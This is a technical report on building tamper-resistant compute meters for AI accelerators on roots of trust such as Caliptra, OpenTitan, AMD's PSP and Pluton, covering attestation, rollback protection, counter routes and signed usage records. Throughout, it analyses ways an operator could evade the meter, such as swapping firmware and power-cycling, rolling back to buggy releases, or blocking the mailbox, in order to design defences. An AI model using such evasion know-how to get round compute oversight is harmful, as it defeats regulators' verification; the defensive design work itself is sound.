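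| Loader | The owner identity key | Debug state, rollback settings, hashes of the vendor's and owner's keys, hash of the loader |
| Runtime | The loader's key | Hash and security version of Caliptra's runtime |
| Leaf | The runtime's key | Update history of Caliptra's runtime since power-on, and measurements of the chip's other firmware |

The verifier has to read the table from the top, because the hash of the metering firmware, in the last row, is credible only if the runtime that reported it is sound. The runtime's soundness depends on the loader, and so on up to the vendor's factory. The signature over the random number shows that the report is fresh, because Caliptra lets the chip use a leaf key only while the measurements in the key's certificate match the chip's current state.

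Certificates from the middle of the chain are poor entries in a registry of chips. The loader's key changes whenever the loader or the security settings change. The owner can also change the owner identity by writing new random data to one of two one-time fuse slots. The factory identity never changes, which makes it the natural entry but also means nobody can renew it after a thief copies the underlying secret. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to register the owner identity when a chip arrives and to rely on the factory identity as little as possible afterwards. A verifier could record both and investigate whenever the owner identity changes.

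### An hour with different firmware

Suppose the accelerator boots at 09:00 with the approved meter $M$, whose hash is $m$. At 14:00 the operator installs $M'$, which has hash $m'$ and halves every count, through a hitless update, which replaces running firmware without restarting the machine. Caliptra accepts a manifest that lists $M'$ because the operator is also the owner and the vendor has left the manifest's vendor flag clear. At 15:00 the operator restores $M$ the same way, and at 16:00 the verifier asks for a report.

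The current hash is $m$, exactly as it was in the morning. If Caliptra reported nothing else, the operator would have got away with it. CHIPS Alliance also requires Caliptra to keep a journey measurement and a reboot counter for each component. Each time the component restarts or changes, Caliptra adds one to the counter and hashes the component's current measurement into the journey. Starting from zero, the journey measurement goes through these values:

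$$J_0 = H(0 \,\|\, m), \qquad J_1 = H(J_0 \,\|\, m'), \qquad J_2 = H(J_1 \,\|\, m)$$

The counter is now 2. To explain $J_2$, the operator has to supply a log of updates, which here would list $m$ at counter 0, $m'$ at counter 1, and $m$ at counter 2. The verifier repeats the hashing, gets $J_2$, and finds $m'$ between the two entries for $m$.

A dishonest operator might instead claim that $M$ restarted twice, which would also bring the counter to 2. The verifier would then compute $H(H(H(0 \,\|\, m) \,\|\, m) \,\|\, m)$, which doesn't equal $J_2$. If the operator withholds the log, the verifier cannot match $J_2$ to any history of approved firmware and should reject the report. Nobody can write a false log that produces the right hash, so the log needs no protection of its own.

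The log doesn't need to list restarts because the counter counts them. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a component boots firmware A, restarts once, moves to firmware B and restarts twice more. The log has two entries, A at 0 and B at 2. Those entries and the final count of 4 are enough to rebuild the boot sequence A, A, B, B, B.

Because none of this includes clock times, the verifier learns that $M'$ ran at some point between power-on and 16:00, but not that it ran for an hour. The verifier would have to distrust every usage record since the last clean report, so frequent reports limit how many records one incident can make untrustworthy.

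#### Attacking the history itself

The meter's journey measurement sits in ordinary memory that Caliptra's runtime manages, so a more skilled operator could attack the runtime. The operator could update Caliptra from release A to an older release B with a known bug, use the bug to rewrite the meter's history, and then update to a sound release C.

Caliptra's PCRs protect against this. Of the 32, PCR0 holds the current measurement of the loader and security settings, and PCR2 holds that of the runtime. PCR1 and PCR3 are cumulative versions that record every change since power-on. The loader extends PCR3 with the hash of each new runtime before that runtime starts. Release B could change the meter's history in memory, but it couldn't remove its own hash from PCR3. Caliptra includes PCR3 in every leaf certificate, so the verifier would see that B had run.

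A verifier should first confirm that every Caliptra release in the PCR3 log was sound, and only then rely on the meter's own journey measurement. A hitless update cannot change the loader or the owner's key, so the operator cannot quietly replace the component that writes to PCR3. If an update would change either, the ROM rejects it and restarts the firmware that was already running.

### What a power cycle erases

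All of this history is lost when the power goes off. CHIPS Alliance lists all 32 PCRs as clear at the start of every cold boot, and the journey measurements and reboot counters also start again. An ordinary warm reset, in which the chip restarts without losing power, keeps the loaded firmware and its memory.

An operator who knows this would avoid hitless updates and instead cut the power at 14:00, boot with $M'$, cut the power again at 15:00, and boot with $M$. The 16:00 report would show a journey of $H(0 \,\|\, m)$ and a counter of 0. If the morning report also showed a counter of 0, the two reports would contain the same measurements, and the verifier could not tell from them that the chip had restarted.

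$M'$ cannot use $M$'s leaf key, so any usage record it signs for that hour still comes with a certificate that contains $m'$. The verifier should therefore check the certificate behind every record, not just request occasional reports. The operator could avoid revealing $m'$ by submitting no records for that hour, which would leave the verifier with missing records rather than evidence of a firmware change.

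Challenges at random times would also help. If they arrive independently and every ten minutes on average, the chance of an hour passing without one is about 0.25%. The chip has to be reachable, and there has to be a rule for what happens when it isn't. Data-centre machines go offline for maintenance, so a single missed challenge proves little.

### Rollback protection

A firmware release's signatures stay valid after someone finds a bug in it. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Caliptra's runtime, which accepted certain mailbox commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address the caller supplied. A caller could have used the bug to move data to or from arbitrary addresses. An operator who could reinstall an affected release might be able to use the bug against the meter.

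Such bugs are common. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search the code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for roots of trust on server boards. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime. The total includes missing safeguards that nobody has shown how to exploit, so it overstates the number of practical attacks. Still, the findings suggest that any approved metering firmware will need replacing fairly often.

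Caliptra blocks old releases with security version numbers. Suppose a buggy meter has version 5 and the fixed one has version 6. While the minimum in the fuses is 5, both will boot. Once someone burns another fuse to raise it to 6, the chip won't boot version 5, even though its signatures are valid, and nobody can lower the minimum again. The manifest has its own version number and fuses, so the vendor can retire an old meter without changing Caliptra's firmware. The fuses for that firmware must allow at least 64 increases, and CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use them sparingly. Sixty-four is probably enough, since one release can fix many bugs.

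Firmware on the chip still has to burn the fuse, and an operator that controls when updates happen may delay this. Another fuse turns off rollback protection for Caliptra's firmware entirely, for platforms where another root of trust handles it. Both settings feed into PCR0 and appear in the loader's certificate, so the verifier can see them and could accept records only from chips whose minimum version is at least 6. A verifier would need an equivalent check on the manifest's version number.

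Caliptra also restricts which secrets older firmware can use. It derives a separate key for each security version. The version 5 key is a one-way function of the version 6 key, so version 6 firmware can compute both, but version 5 firmware cannot compute the version 6 key. The ROM tracks the lowest version that has run since power-on and gives out only the key for that version. If Caliptra drops from version 6 to version 5 and then returns, it cannot access the version 6 key until the next power cycle. A meter could use the version 6 key to protect data it stores outside the chip. However, the restriction depends on the version of Caliptra's own firmware, so replacing only the metering code on the MCU would not trigger it.

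AMD's first-generation EPYC server processors lacked rollback protection. In 2019, researchers showed that the chips accepted older PSP firmware with flaws that AMD had already fixed. They used those flaws to extract the keys behind the chips' attestation reports and could then forge reports. Later EPYC chips derive the attestation key from a chip secret and the version numbers of the PSP's firmware, not from a hash of the code. For a meter this is weaker than DICE, because AMD could sign an altered build under an existing version number and the key would stay the same.

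### Who signs the firmware in each design

| Design | Signs the root of trust's own firmware | Would sign the metering code | Can the signer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Vendor and owner together | Owner, plus the vendor if the vendor requires it (in the MCU) | The owner can, at a cold boot, unless the fuses fix the owner's key |
| OpenTitan | Silicon creator, for the first updatable stage | Silicon owner, unless the creator builds it into that stage | The owner can |
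| AMD PSP | AMD | AMD | No outside party can become a signer |
| Pluton | Microsoft | Microsoft | No outside party can become a signer |

Caliptra's own firmware must be signed by both the vendor and the owner, so an operator that holds the owner key still cannot alter the Core's code, and the vendor cannot force an update on the owner. CHIPS Alliance designed the owner's role for cloud companies that want control over what runs on the chips they buy. In metering, the cloud company is usually the party being metered, and nothing in the design prevents it from holding the owner key. The loader's certificate includes a hash of that key, so a verifier can at least tell whose key it is.

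In OpenTitan, two parties sign different layers of firmware. On Earl Grey, the discrete chip, the ROM checks the next stage (ROM_EXT) against the keys of the silicon creator, the company responsible for the chip. ROM_EXT then checks the firmware of the silicon owner, the current holder of the device. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the creator as fixed and the owner as changeable. According to MacDonald and colleagues, owner code can send ROM_EXT a request to raise the minimum security version or transfer the chip to a new owner. A meter in the owner's layer could disappear when the chip is resold, and an operator that owns the chip would decide when old versions of the meter stop working. Putting the meter in ROM_EXT would avoid both problems, but the creator would have to maintain it.

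OpenTitan's keys also depend on the firmware. According to OpenTitan, a hardware key manager mixes the measurement of ROM_EXT into its secret at each boot and never reveals the secret to software. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes owner keys that depend on both the software and a key version.

**PSP and Pluton.** AMD alone signs PSP firmware. Server makers can fuse their own key for checking the BIOS on EPYC systems, but this doesn't let them sign code for the PSP. Microsoft likewise signs Pluton's firmware. On Windows PCs, Pluton first loads its firmware from the motherboard's flash memory, and Windows then replaces it if a newer version is available. A PC running another operating system might keep the older version, so a verifier could not assume a metering update had reached every machine.

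A single signer is convenient for a regulator because the operator cannot approve its own meter, but the verifier must then trust the signing company. AMD or Microsoft could sign a special build for a favoured customer or at the request of its own government. A verifier could reject any unlisted build if each company published the hashes of all its signed builds in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

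In Caliptra's subsystem mode, someone without a signing key can still get into a production chip by unlocking it with a debug key. The ROM sends a random challenge, and the requester returns it signed with keys whose hash the chip already stores. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to clear its secrets whenever the wider chip enters a debug state, so the holder of a debug key could stop a meter but should not be able to make it sign false records. The vendor decides what each debug level unlocks on its own chip, so a reviewer would need to check that no level gives access to the MCU while Caliptra still counts as locked.

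### A regulator as signer or verifier

A regulator could approve metering firmware before it runs by adding its own signature. On Caliptra, the simplest way is for the regulator to take over the owner's role. The factory would burn a hash of the regulator's key into the owner fuses, and the chip would then reject any Caliptra firmware or manifest that the regulator had not signed. This needs no hardware change, but the cloud company would lose control over all the firmware that Caliptra authorises, of which the meter is a small part. If a separate OpenTitan chip did only the metering, the regulator could be its silicon owner and the operator would give up much less control.

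A third signature on the manifest would not change the owner's role. Caliptra's updatable runtime checks the manifest, so the Caliptra project could add a check for the third signature without new silicon. The project would have to raise the security version at the same time, or an operator could roll back to a release that lacks the check.

The main argument for requiring a regulator's signature is that it defeats the power-cycle trick. $M'$ never runs, so there is no trace to erase, and the chip enforces the rule even when it is offline. The main argument against it is that every firmware fix would have to wait for the regulator, and a serious bug in a data centre may need fixing within days. The regulator's key would also become a target for theft, although a thief would still need the vendor's signature to install a false version of Caliptra's own firmware. Under a treaty, each state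 would give a rival a veto over updates to its chips.

The regulator could instead keep a list of approved firmware hashes and sign nothing. Caliptra already supports this, including in passive mode. Several verifiers can keep separate lists for the same chip, and none of them can block an urgent patch. The operator can install the patch immediately, and its records count as provisional until verifiers add the new hash to their lists. With five vendors, four products each and six releases in use, a verifier would have only 120 combinations to track.

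Most of the work would be reviewing code before its hash goes on the list. Each Caliptra image has a field for its source code's identifier, so a reviewer can rebuild the image from the public code and compare hashes, if the build process produces identical output every time. NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft under SAFE, the Open Compute Project's scheme for outside security reviews. SAFE reviewers issue a short signed report with the hash of the firmware they examined, which is close to what a verifier's list would need. For the PSP and Pluton, the regulator would need confidential access to the source code.

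A list doesn't stop altered firmware from running. An operator can run it and then cut the power, leaving the verifier with a gap in the records to investigate. That is probably enough for a domestic regulator that can inspect and fine cloud companies, and a list could start with features Caliptra already has. A treaty body would have more reason to want a signature, since a state racing to finish a training run might not care if its rival noticed the missing hours afterwards.

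## Getting the accelerator's counts into the root of trust

None of the four designs has a documented way to bring an accelerator's activity counts into the root of trust. Among the open designs, Caliptra's subsystem mode and OpenTitan's Darjeeling come closest, because both can read registers elsewhere on the chip. AMD's PSP can probably reach the right registers in Instinct GPUs, but only AMD can sign the code that would read them. In Caliptra's passive mode, and on PCs with Pluton, the root of trust would have to accept whatever number another processor sent it.

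### Three routes for a count

A usage record starts at a counter near the accelerator's arithmetic units. The count must reach the root of trust, and the route determines who could change it on the way.

The chip's designers could run dedicated wires from the counter to the root of trust. No software would handle the count, so the operator's code couldn't alter it. Falsifying the count would require a change to the design, a dishonest factory or a physical attack on the chip. The drawback is that, years before the chip ships, the designers must choose what to count, and no firmware update can change that choice.

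The root of trust could instead read the counter over the chip's internal bus, the shared wiring through which processors reach each other's registers. Accelerator firmware doesn't handle the number on this route either, but it may be able to tamper with the counter before the read. Performance counters usually have control registers that select which event to count and can pause or reset the count. A driver with access to those registers could set the counter to count a rare event, and the root of trust would then sign a very low count. Someone who can reprogram the bus's address map could also redirect the read to a different register.

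The simplest method is for accelerator firmware to read the counter and send the value through the mailbox. This needs no new hardware, but changing one line of that firmware could halve every count. Measured boot lets the verifier identify which firmware started, but the verifier must still trust that firmware to report the count correctly.

| Route | Who could falsify the count | What the chip needs |
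|---|---|---|
| Dedicated wires | The vendor, the factory, or someone who can attack the chip physically | New silicon |
| Bus reads | All of the above, plus anyone who can write to the counter's control registers or change the address map | A root of trust with bus access, and counters that block other writers |
| Mailbox messages | All of the above, plus anyone who controls the sending firmware | A firmware update |

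Ansari rates today's performance counters as the weakest basis for a meter, and they would be weak on both routes that use software. Moving the root of trust closer to the counter doesn't stop other firmware from accessing the counter, so the vendor would also have to lock the control registers.

### A signed number can still be false

Suppose an accelerator performs $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations in an hour, but its firmware reports $1.8 \times 10^{18}$. The root of trust signs the record with a key that nobody has copied, and the verifier finds the signature and sequence number correct. The signature proves which chip reported the number, but it is no evidence that the number is accurate.

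Boot hashes have the same weakness. CHIPS Alliance gives a countermeasure for every entry in Caliptra's threat table except incorrect boot hashes, whether an attacker alters the hash in transit or the chip itself sends a false one. Among the other threats, for example, it recommends environmental monitoring against an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage or clock to corrupt the identity of a mailbox caller. It doesn't explain the gap, but it may consider the vendor responsible for ensuring that the surrounding chip reports accurately, which would fit Caliptra's deliberately small scope.

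False counts are harder to detect than false hashes, because the verifier knows in advance which firmware hashes are acceptable but has no such list for counts. Any number from zero to $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ is possible for an hour on this chip, so a false count of half the maximum looks the same as a true count from a chip that was busy half the time. In subsystem mode, Caliptra hashes the MCU firmware itself. The equivalent for metering would be for the root of trust to read the counts itself, through wires or the bus.

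Verifiers could also compare the count with power measurements, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes as a cross-check on other metrics. If an accelerator draws full power for an hour but reports half its maximum work, that would warrant investigation. Some workloads would produce this pattern even with an accurate count, however, because moving data to and from memory also uses a lot of energy. A power check would therefore detect a report of a tenth of the true figure more reliably than a report of 80%. The power readings would also need their own trustworthy route to the verifier.

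### Caliptra in passive mode

In passive mode, Caliptra can receive counts only through the mailbox. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* sets out the exchange, which for a usage count would go like this:

1. The accelerator's firmware reads the mailbox's lock register. If it reads 0, the firmware now holds the mailbox, and the hardware sets the register to 1 to keep other senders out.
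2. The firmware writes a command code, the length of the message, and the message itself.
3. It writes to the execute register, which interrupts Caliptra's processor.
4. It checks a status register until Caliptra reports success, failure or a response to collect.
5. It collects any response and clears the execute register, which frees the mailbox.

Every request on the bus carries a 32-bit caller identifier, AXI_USER. Caliptra always accepts one default identifier, has room for five more, and ignores requests with any other identifier. The vendor can fix the list of accepted identifiers in silicon or have boot code write and lock it. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends locking the list before any updatable firmware runs, because later code could otherwise add itself.

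For metering, the vendor could allow the accelerator's management controller to use the mailbox and exclude the interface that connects to the host machine, so that the operator's driver could not send counts directly. However, the identifier distinguishes only hardware blocks, not the programs running on them. If the operator gets its own code onto the management controller, that code's messages will carry the approved identifier.

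Caliptra also cannot request a count. CHIPS Alliance rules out any mailbox command from Caliptra that needs a response from the rest of the chip, so the sending firmware would control when counts are reported. Access to the mailbox is first come, first served, and an approved sender that takes the lock and never releases it can block all other senders indefinitely. Caliptra's firmware can force the lock open, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't require it to. An operator who controlled any approved sender might therefore be able to delay the counts by holding the lock.

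Caliptra has some of the hardware for the other two routes, but CHIPS Alliance allows neither in this mode. Vendors must not connect the circuit that lets Caliptra start its own bus reads. Caliptra also has 64 general-purpose input wires, and a change on any of them interrupts its processor. One wire reports whether the chip has erased its fuses. Vendors must tie the other 63 to zero and may not assign their own uses to them, because CHIPS Alliance wants every chip to keep the security properties that the founders intended.

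Those wires would suit a meter well. An accelerator that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second could flip one wire after every $2^{50}$ operations, or about every 1.1 seconds at full speed. Caliptra would count about 3,200 flips in an hour at that speed, with an error of at most about one flip, or 0.03%. The Caliptra project would first have to assign this function to a wire and add the counting code to its standard firmware, and vendors would have to build the circuit that drives the wire.

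### Caliptra in subsystem mode

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes a direct memory access (DMA) engine, a circuit that copies data between addresses. In subsystem mode, Caliptra's firmware can use this engine to read from the rest of the chip, and can take the result directly or send it to the mailbox. One transfer can move up to 1 MiB, though reading a counter would take only 4 or 8 bytes. The firmware has to know in advance which addresses it may use, and those differ from chip to chip.

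The Core could therefore read an accelerator's counters, but the adopt-as-is rule prevents a vendor from adding the code to do so. That rule doesn't apply to the MCU. CHIPS Alliance requires the MCU's bus interface to connect directly to the chip's internal network so that the MCU can manage the chip by reading and writing registers. The MCU must not contain cryptographic functions, so it has to request signatures from Caliptra. In a Caliptra meter, the MCU would therefore read the counter and build the usage record, and the Core would sign it.

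CHIPS Alliance also requires the hardware, rather than the MCU's firmware, to attach the MCU's identifier to every request it sends. A vendor could therefore protect the counter by making its control registers accept writes only from the MCU. Developers who use the counters for performance tuning would object, because they need to reset them and choose which events they count. The vendor could keep the existing counters for developers and add a separate set for metering. The secure meters that O'Gara and colleagues propose would work similarly, but would allow resets in agreed circumstances, such as a licence renewal.

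The counter and the bus are outside Caliptra. Each chip has a different internal network, so CHIPS Alliance leaves the network to the vendor and tests Caliptra with a simulated one. A reviewer with all of Caliptra's source code could confirm that the MCU reads a certain address once a second, but would need the vendor's design files to confirm that the address leads to a counter of floating-point operations and that the counter includes all the arithmetic units.

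The MCU can also have a mailbox in a reserved part of its memory. To save time, a vendor might let accelerator firmware send counts to the MCU through it, which would bring back the weakness of passive mode even though the chip has a better way to get the counts. Attestation alone would not reveal this, so someone would have to read the metering code to see where its counts come from.

### OpenTitan Darjeeling

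Darjeeling's mailbox works much like Caliptra's. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer’s Guide*, messages consist of 32-bit words, and a response can be at most 4 KiB, which is plenty for a usage record. OpenTitan's *Registers* lists a setting that locks the range of memory addresses the mailbox uses, so later code cannot change it.

Darjeeling can also read the rest of the chip, using a DMA controller and a bridge through which its Ibex processor can reach addresses outside the root of trust. As with the MCU, the vendor would have to connect the accelerator's counter registers to that bridge and stop other blocks from writing to them. Unlike in Caliptra, a single processor could read the counter, build the record and sign it, so the count would not have to pass from one processor to another.

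Adding wires may also be easier with OpenTitan because, unlike Caliptra, it doesn't ban assigning new functions to inputs. But if a vendor modified the design this way, an earlier review of the standard version would no longer cover the whole block.

### AMD's PSP

Besides checking firmware, the PSP runs trusted applications, according to the Linux kernel's documentation for AMD's GPU driver. These small signed programs run separately from the driver. One of them, for reliability, availability and serviceability (RAS), handles hardware errors. If it collected error counts from around the GPU, it would be a working example of a root of trust reading an accelerator's counters.

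It doesn't appear to do that. Linux users can read an error count for each GPU block from a file, but the driver fills that file by reading hardware registers directly or by querying the System Management Unit (SMU), the power management controller. The RAS application mainly turns error handling on and off for individual blocks and injects errors for testing. Another trusted application reports how GPUs are connected to one another.

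These applications still suggest that the PSP can access most of what a meter would need. Injecting an error into a memory controller requires access to that controller, and the RAS application's status information includes a flag for a failed register access. AMD could probably write a trusted application that reads activity counters over the same paths. Outsiders cannot test this unless AMD signs their application.

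On recent Instinct chips, the SMU already accumulates totals for GPU activity, memory activity and the data sent over links between GPUs. The driver receives these totals for monitoring, but it runs on the operator's machine and is open source, so an operator can easily change what it reports. Having the driver pass the totals to the PSP for signing would therefore achieve very little, and the SMU would have to send them to the PSP inside the chip. A meter would also have to cover every die in the package, since an MI300X has eight compute dies, each with its own counters.

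### Pluton and NVIDIA's processors

Pluton can protect keys inside a PC processor, but Microsoft has not published any way for it to read counters from a graphics card, which is a separate device with its own security processor. In its usual role as a TPM, Pluton receives commands from Windows. Windows could get a count from the graphics driver and pass it to Pluton to sign, but every step before the signature would run on a machine that the operator administers.

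Connecting Pluton to AI hardware on the same die would be more realistic. Many recent laptop processors include a neural processing unit, which runs small AI models, and AMD, Intel or Qualcomm could connect that unit's counters to Pluton in a future chip. These units typically perform around $5 \times 10^{13}$ low-precision operations a second, so one would need over 6,000 years to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

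On NVIDIA's chips, the GSP is the natural place to collect counts. But the H100's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the cloud company, turns off all performance counters because detailed readings could leak information about the customer's work. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on but lacks the security protections, so an outside verifier cannot get ordinary counter readings from a fully protected H100.

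It isn't clear whether NVIDIA's signed firmware can still read the counters in the protected mode. If it can, NVIDIA could block everyone else from reading them and have the GSP release only an hourly total. An attacker could learn far less from that total than from readings taken thousands of times a second.

### TitanCFI and Intel On Demand

*TitanCFI* (Parisi, Musa and colleagues, 2024) uses an OpenTitan root of trust to monitor another processor and catch attacks that hijack a running program. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to which it should return afterwards. An attacker who overwrites that address can redirect the program. TitanCFI keeps a second copy of every return address in OpenTitan's private memory and compares the two when the function ends.

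The researchers used a chip design for small drones with a 64-bit main processor called CVA6. They added filters at the last stage of CVA6's pipeline, where each instruction completes. The filters pick out calls, returns and indirect jumps and pack the details of each into 224 bits. Another new circuit sends these packets over the chip's bus to a dedicated mailbox and interrupts OpenTitan's processor. OpenTitan checks the packet and writes back a verdict. If packets arrive faster than OpenTitan can check them, a short queue fills and CVA6 has to wait.

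TitanCFI filters events in hardware, so the count never depends on software running on CVA6. This is the part of the design most worth copying in a meter. TitanCFI combines the routes by collecting the data in new circuits and delivering it through a mailbox. Parisi and colleagues assume that nothing else on the chip can tamper with that mailbox, and they suggest memory protection settings to ensure this. An operator who controls the main processor's most privileged code might be able to change such settings, so a meter would need stronger protection for the mailbox.

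Parisi and colleagues compared three versions, running 32 small benchmark programs with a queue of eight packets:

| Version | Cycles per check | Programs slowed by less than 10% | Worst slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan sleeps until an interrupt | 267 | 19 of 32 | 4,311% |
| OpenTitan keeps checking the mailbox | 112 | 23 of 32 | 1,752% |
| The same, with faster memory access | 73 | 25 of 32 | 1,108% |

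In the slowest version, handling the interrupt took about 60% of the time. The fastest version assumes a partial redesign of OpenTitan's internals that the researchers did not build. They tested the hardware design on a reprogrammable chip and estimated the slowdowns from simulated runs, so none of these figures were measured on finished silicon. The additions took up less than 1% of the design.

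The worst case in all three versions was a matrix program called mm, which has a call, return or indirect jump about every six cycles. Even at 73 cycles per check, the processor spent over 90% of its time waiting. Parisi and colleagues point out that nobody would normally protect such a program against hijacking. But matrix multiplication is most of what an AI accelerator does, and a meter that sent every operation to the root of trust would be far too slow. The accelerator has to add up its own operations in hardware and let the root of trust collect the total.

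Some of Intel's Xeon server processors can keep something closer to a usage record. They ship with features switched off, such as built-in compression accelerators, which customers can pay to activate later through Intel On Demand. The processor can track how long each group of features has been in use. Software can fetch a certificate of those totals through a read-only file called `meter_certificate`, which is listed in the Linux kernel's documentation. According to Linux's decoding tool, the certificate contains a processor identifier, a unit of time and a count for each group of features.

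According to the kernel developers, the processor updates the certificate only every eight hours. They later added a second file with the current values, but these are not attested. Intel has not explained how the counts travel inside the chip, so we can't tell which of the three routes it uses. Seen from the outside, the operating system only carries the finished certificate and has no part in producing the numbers. A compute meter needs the same separation.

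Unlike a compute meter, Intel On Demand measures time rather than work, so a feature that sits idle for an hour might count the same as one at full load. Intel also designs the processor, defines the meter and bills the customer, whereas the verifier in compute metering is an outsider. A customer who cheats Intel saves only a licence fee. Intel On Demand is still good evidence that a large chip maker can put a meter inside a mass-market processor and deliver its totals through an ordinary Linux driver.

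### How often to read the counter

A counter has a fixed number of bits and starts again from zero when it runs out. If it has $n$ bits and goes up $f$ times a second, it wraps after

$$T = \frac{2^n}{f}$$

For a counter of clock cycles at 1.8 GHz, 32 bits last about 2.4 seconds and 48 bits about 43 hours. Counting single floating-point operations is much more demanding, because the accelerator in the example performs $10^{15}$ of them a second:

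| Counter width | Clock cycles at 1.8 GHz | Single operations at $10^{15}$ a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.4 seconds | 4.3 microseconds |
| 48 bits | 43 hours | 0.28 seconds |
| 64 bits | 325 years | 5.1 hours |

A root of trust that had to read a register every 4 microseconds could do little else. Designers can avoid this by counting in larger units. A 48-bit counter that goes up once for every $2^{20}$ operations (about a million) would take 82 hours to overflow.

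The root of trust calculates the increase in an $n$-bit counter by subtracting the earlier reading from the later one, modulo $2^n$. The result is correct even if the counter wraps, provided it advanced by less than $2^n$ between readings. Suppose the root of trust reads a 32-bit cycle counter every 3 seconds, and the chip runs through 5.4 billion cycles in that time. The counter wraps after 4.29 billion, so the subtraction gives only the remaining 1.1 billion. The meter would record about 20% of the true figure in each interval, and every record would carry a valid signature.

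Reading the counter once a second would leave a safe margin and take almost no processor time. CHIPS Alliance tested the Caliptra Core's design at 400 MHz. If a reading took as long as TitanCFI's slowest check, a processor at that speed would spend less than a millionth of its time on readings. The danger is that an operator who can hold the mailbox lock for a few seconds at a time could delay the readings and make a 32-bit meter miss most of the work, without touching the counter or the metering firmware.

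The metering firmware should therefore check how much time has passed since the last reading and mark the record if the gap was too long. This requires a reliable clock. Caliptra has a timer, but CHIPS Alliance leaves the surrounding chip to configure its frequency. If someone sets that frequency wrongly, Caliptra could measure a 3-second gap as 1.5 seconds. A wider counter is the simpler solution, because an operator would have to block readings of a 48-bit cycle counter for nearly two days to gain anything.

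Wide counters also make unexpected resets easier to detect. Suppose the last reading was 1,000 and the next is 200. With a 32-bit counter, the subtraction gives 4,294,966,496 cycles, which is possible if the readings were slightly more than 2 seconds apart, so the firmware cannot tell whether the counter wrapped or someone reset it. With a 48-bit counter, the same readings would imply 43 hours of work in a couple of seconds, so the firmware could confidently flag a reset.

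Wide counters need more care to read, however, because firmware on the Caliptra Core can access only 32 bits at a time and has to read a 64-bit counter in two halves. Suppose the upper half is 1 and the lower half is at its maximum when the firmware reads the upper half. One cycle later the counter ticks over, making the upper half 2 and the lower half 0. The firmware then reads 0 from the lower half and combines it with the old 1, which gives a value about 4.3 billion too low. The usual remedy is to read the upper half again and start over if it has changed, or to have the hardware freeze a copy of the whole counter before the first read.

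### How much of the chip the root of trust has to see

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much of a chip's state a secure processor has to see. They suggest that access to performance counters might be enough, or that the processor might need to read the memory where the accelerator keeps the model and its data. Greater access raises the risk of leaking confidential information and gives an attacker more ways in.

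A few totals would probably be enough to measure operations against a legal threshold. O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter to count arithmetic operations, data movement, total instructions and the use of tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices). An operator who wanted to hide work would have to falsify several of these counts consistently. Dedicated wires could carry all of them without giving the root of trust access to anything else.

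Telling training apart from other uses is harder. O'Gara and colleagues think that large training runs might be recognisable by steady, high utilisation and by the pattern of communication between chips, but an operator could disguise them by adding irrelevant computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes richer sources of data than counters. A security processor could inspect the programs sent to the accelerator, if the accelerator can be trusted to run them as sent, or it could copy the accelerator's memory for an auditor. In each case, the data is more trustworthy if it is measured inside a protected enclosure and passes through fewer vulnerable or hard-to-audit parts. Placing the security processor on a data path that the accelerator cannot avoid is one way to make the data more trustworthy.

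Bus access would be the most awkward route for privacy. The DMA engine in Caliptra's subsystem mode accepts 64-bit addresses, so on a chip that didn't restrict it, it could read model weights as well as counters. A vendor can limit this in the chip's internal network by letting the MCU and the Core reach the metering registers but not the accelerator's main memory. The operator would want proof of that limit before accepting the meter, but Caliptra's public source code doesn't cover the part of the chip that contains the limit and the route to the counter.

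## Signing usage records and keeping them complete across resets

All four designs could sign usage records fast enough for a meter, but keeping the records complete is harder. An operator can cut a chip's power before its latest records reach the verifier, and only OpenTitan's discrete chip, Earl Grey, appears to have its own storage that would preserve them.

### The fields of a record

A usable record fits in 128 bytes. This layout is one way to fill them:

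| Field | Bytes | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 16 | Matches the record to a chip in the registry |
| Firmware hash | 48 | Lets the verifier reject counts from a meter that nobody approved |
| Boot number | 4 | A skipped number reveals a session with no records |
| Sequence number | 8 | A skipped number reveals a missing record within a session |
| Interval | 12 | Gives the start and length of the period, in time since boot |
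| Counts | 24 | Three 64-bit totals: arithmetic operations, data moved on and off the chip, and clock cycles |
| Verifier's nonce | 16 | A random number from the verifier, which proves that the chip made the record after the verifier sent it |

The counts should be running totals since the chip booted, not separate figures for each minute. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a chip does $6 \times 10^{16}$ a minute, so record 120 has a total of $7.2 \times 10^{18}$. If records 121 and 122 go missing, record 123 still has a total of $7.38 \times 10^{18}$, and the verifier can see that the chip did three minutes of work in between. Missing records in the middle of a session then cost the verifier some detail but no operations. (To avoid overflow, the meter would count in units of about a million operations.)

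No two records from one chip should share both a boot number and a sequence number. If the verifier receives two different records with boot number 41 and sequence number 300, someone has probably copied the chip's key.

The nonce doesn't have to change every minute. The metering firmware can copy the latest one into each record until the verifier sends another.

### Signing every record

The most direct approach is to sign each record as the meter produces it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* lists several mailbox commands that could do this, which differ mainly in the key they use.

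The best fit for signing usage records is `Sign`, a command of the DPE, the interface that issues leaf keys. The metering firmware hashes the record and sends the hash to Caliptra in the `INVOKE_DPE_COMMAND` mailbox command. Caliptra derives the leaf key, signs the hash and erases the key. Since the leaf key depends on the metering firmware, the signature is also evidence of which meter made the record.

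`SIGN_WITH_EXPORTED_ECDSA` does a similar job with a secret that Caliptra has already set aside. Only one hardware block on the chip, named in the signed firmware image, may call it. In a Caliptra meter, that block would presumably be the MCU.

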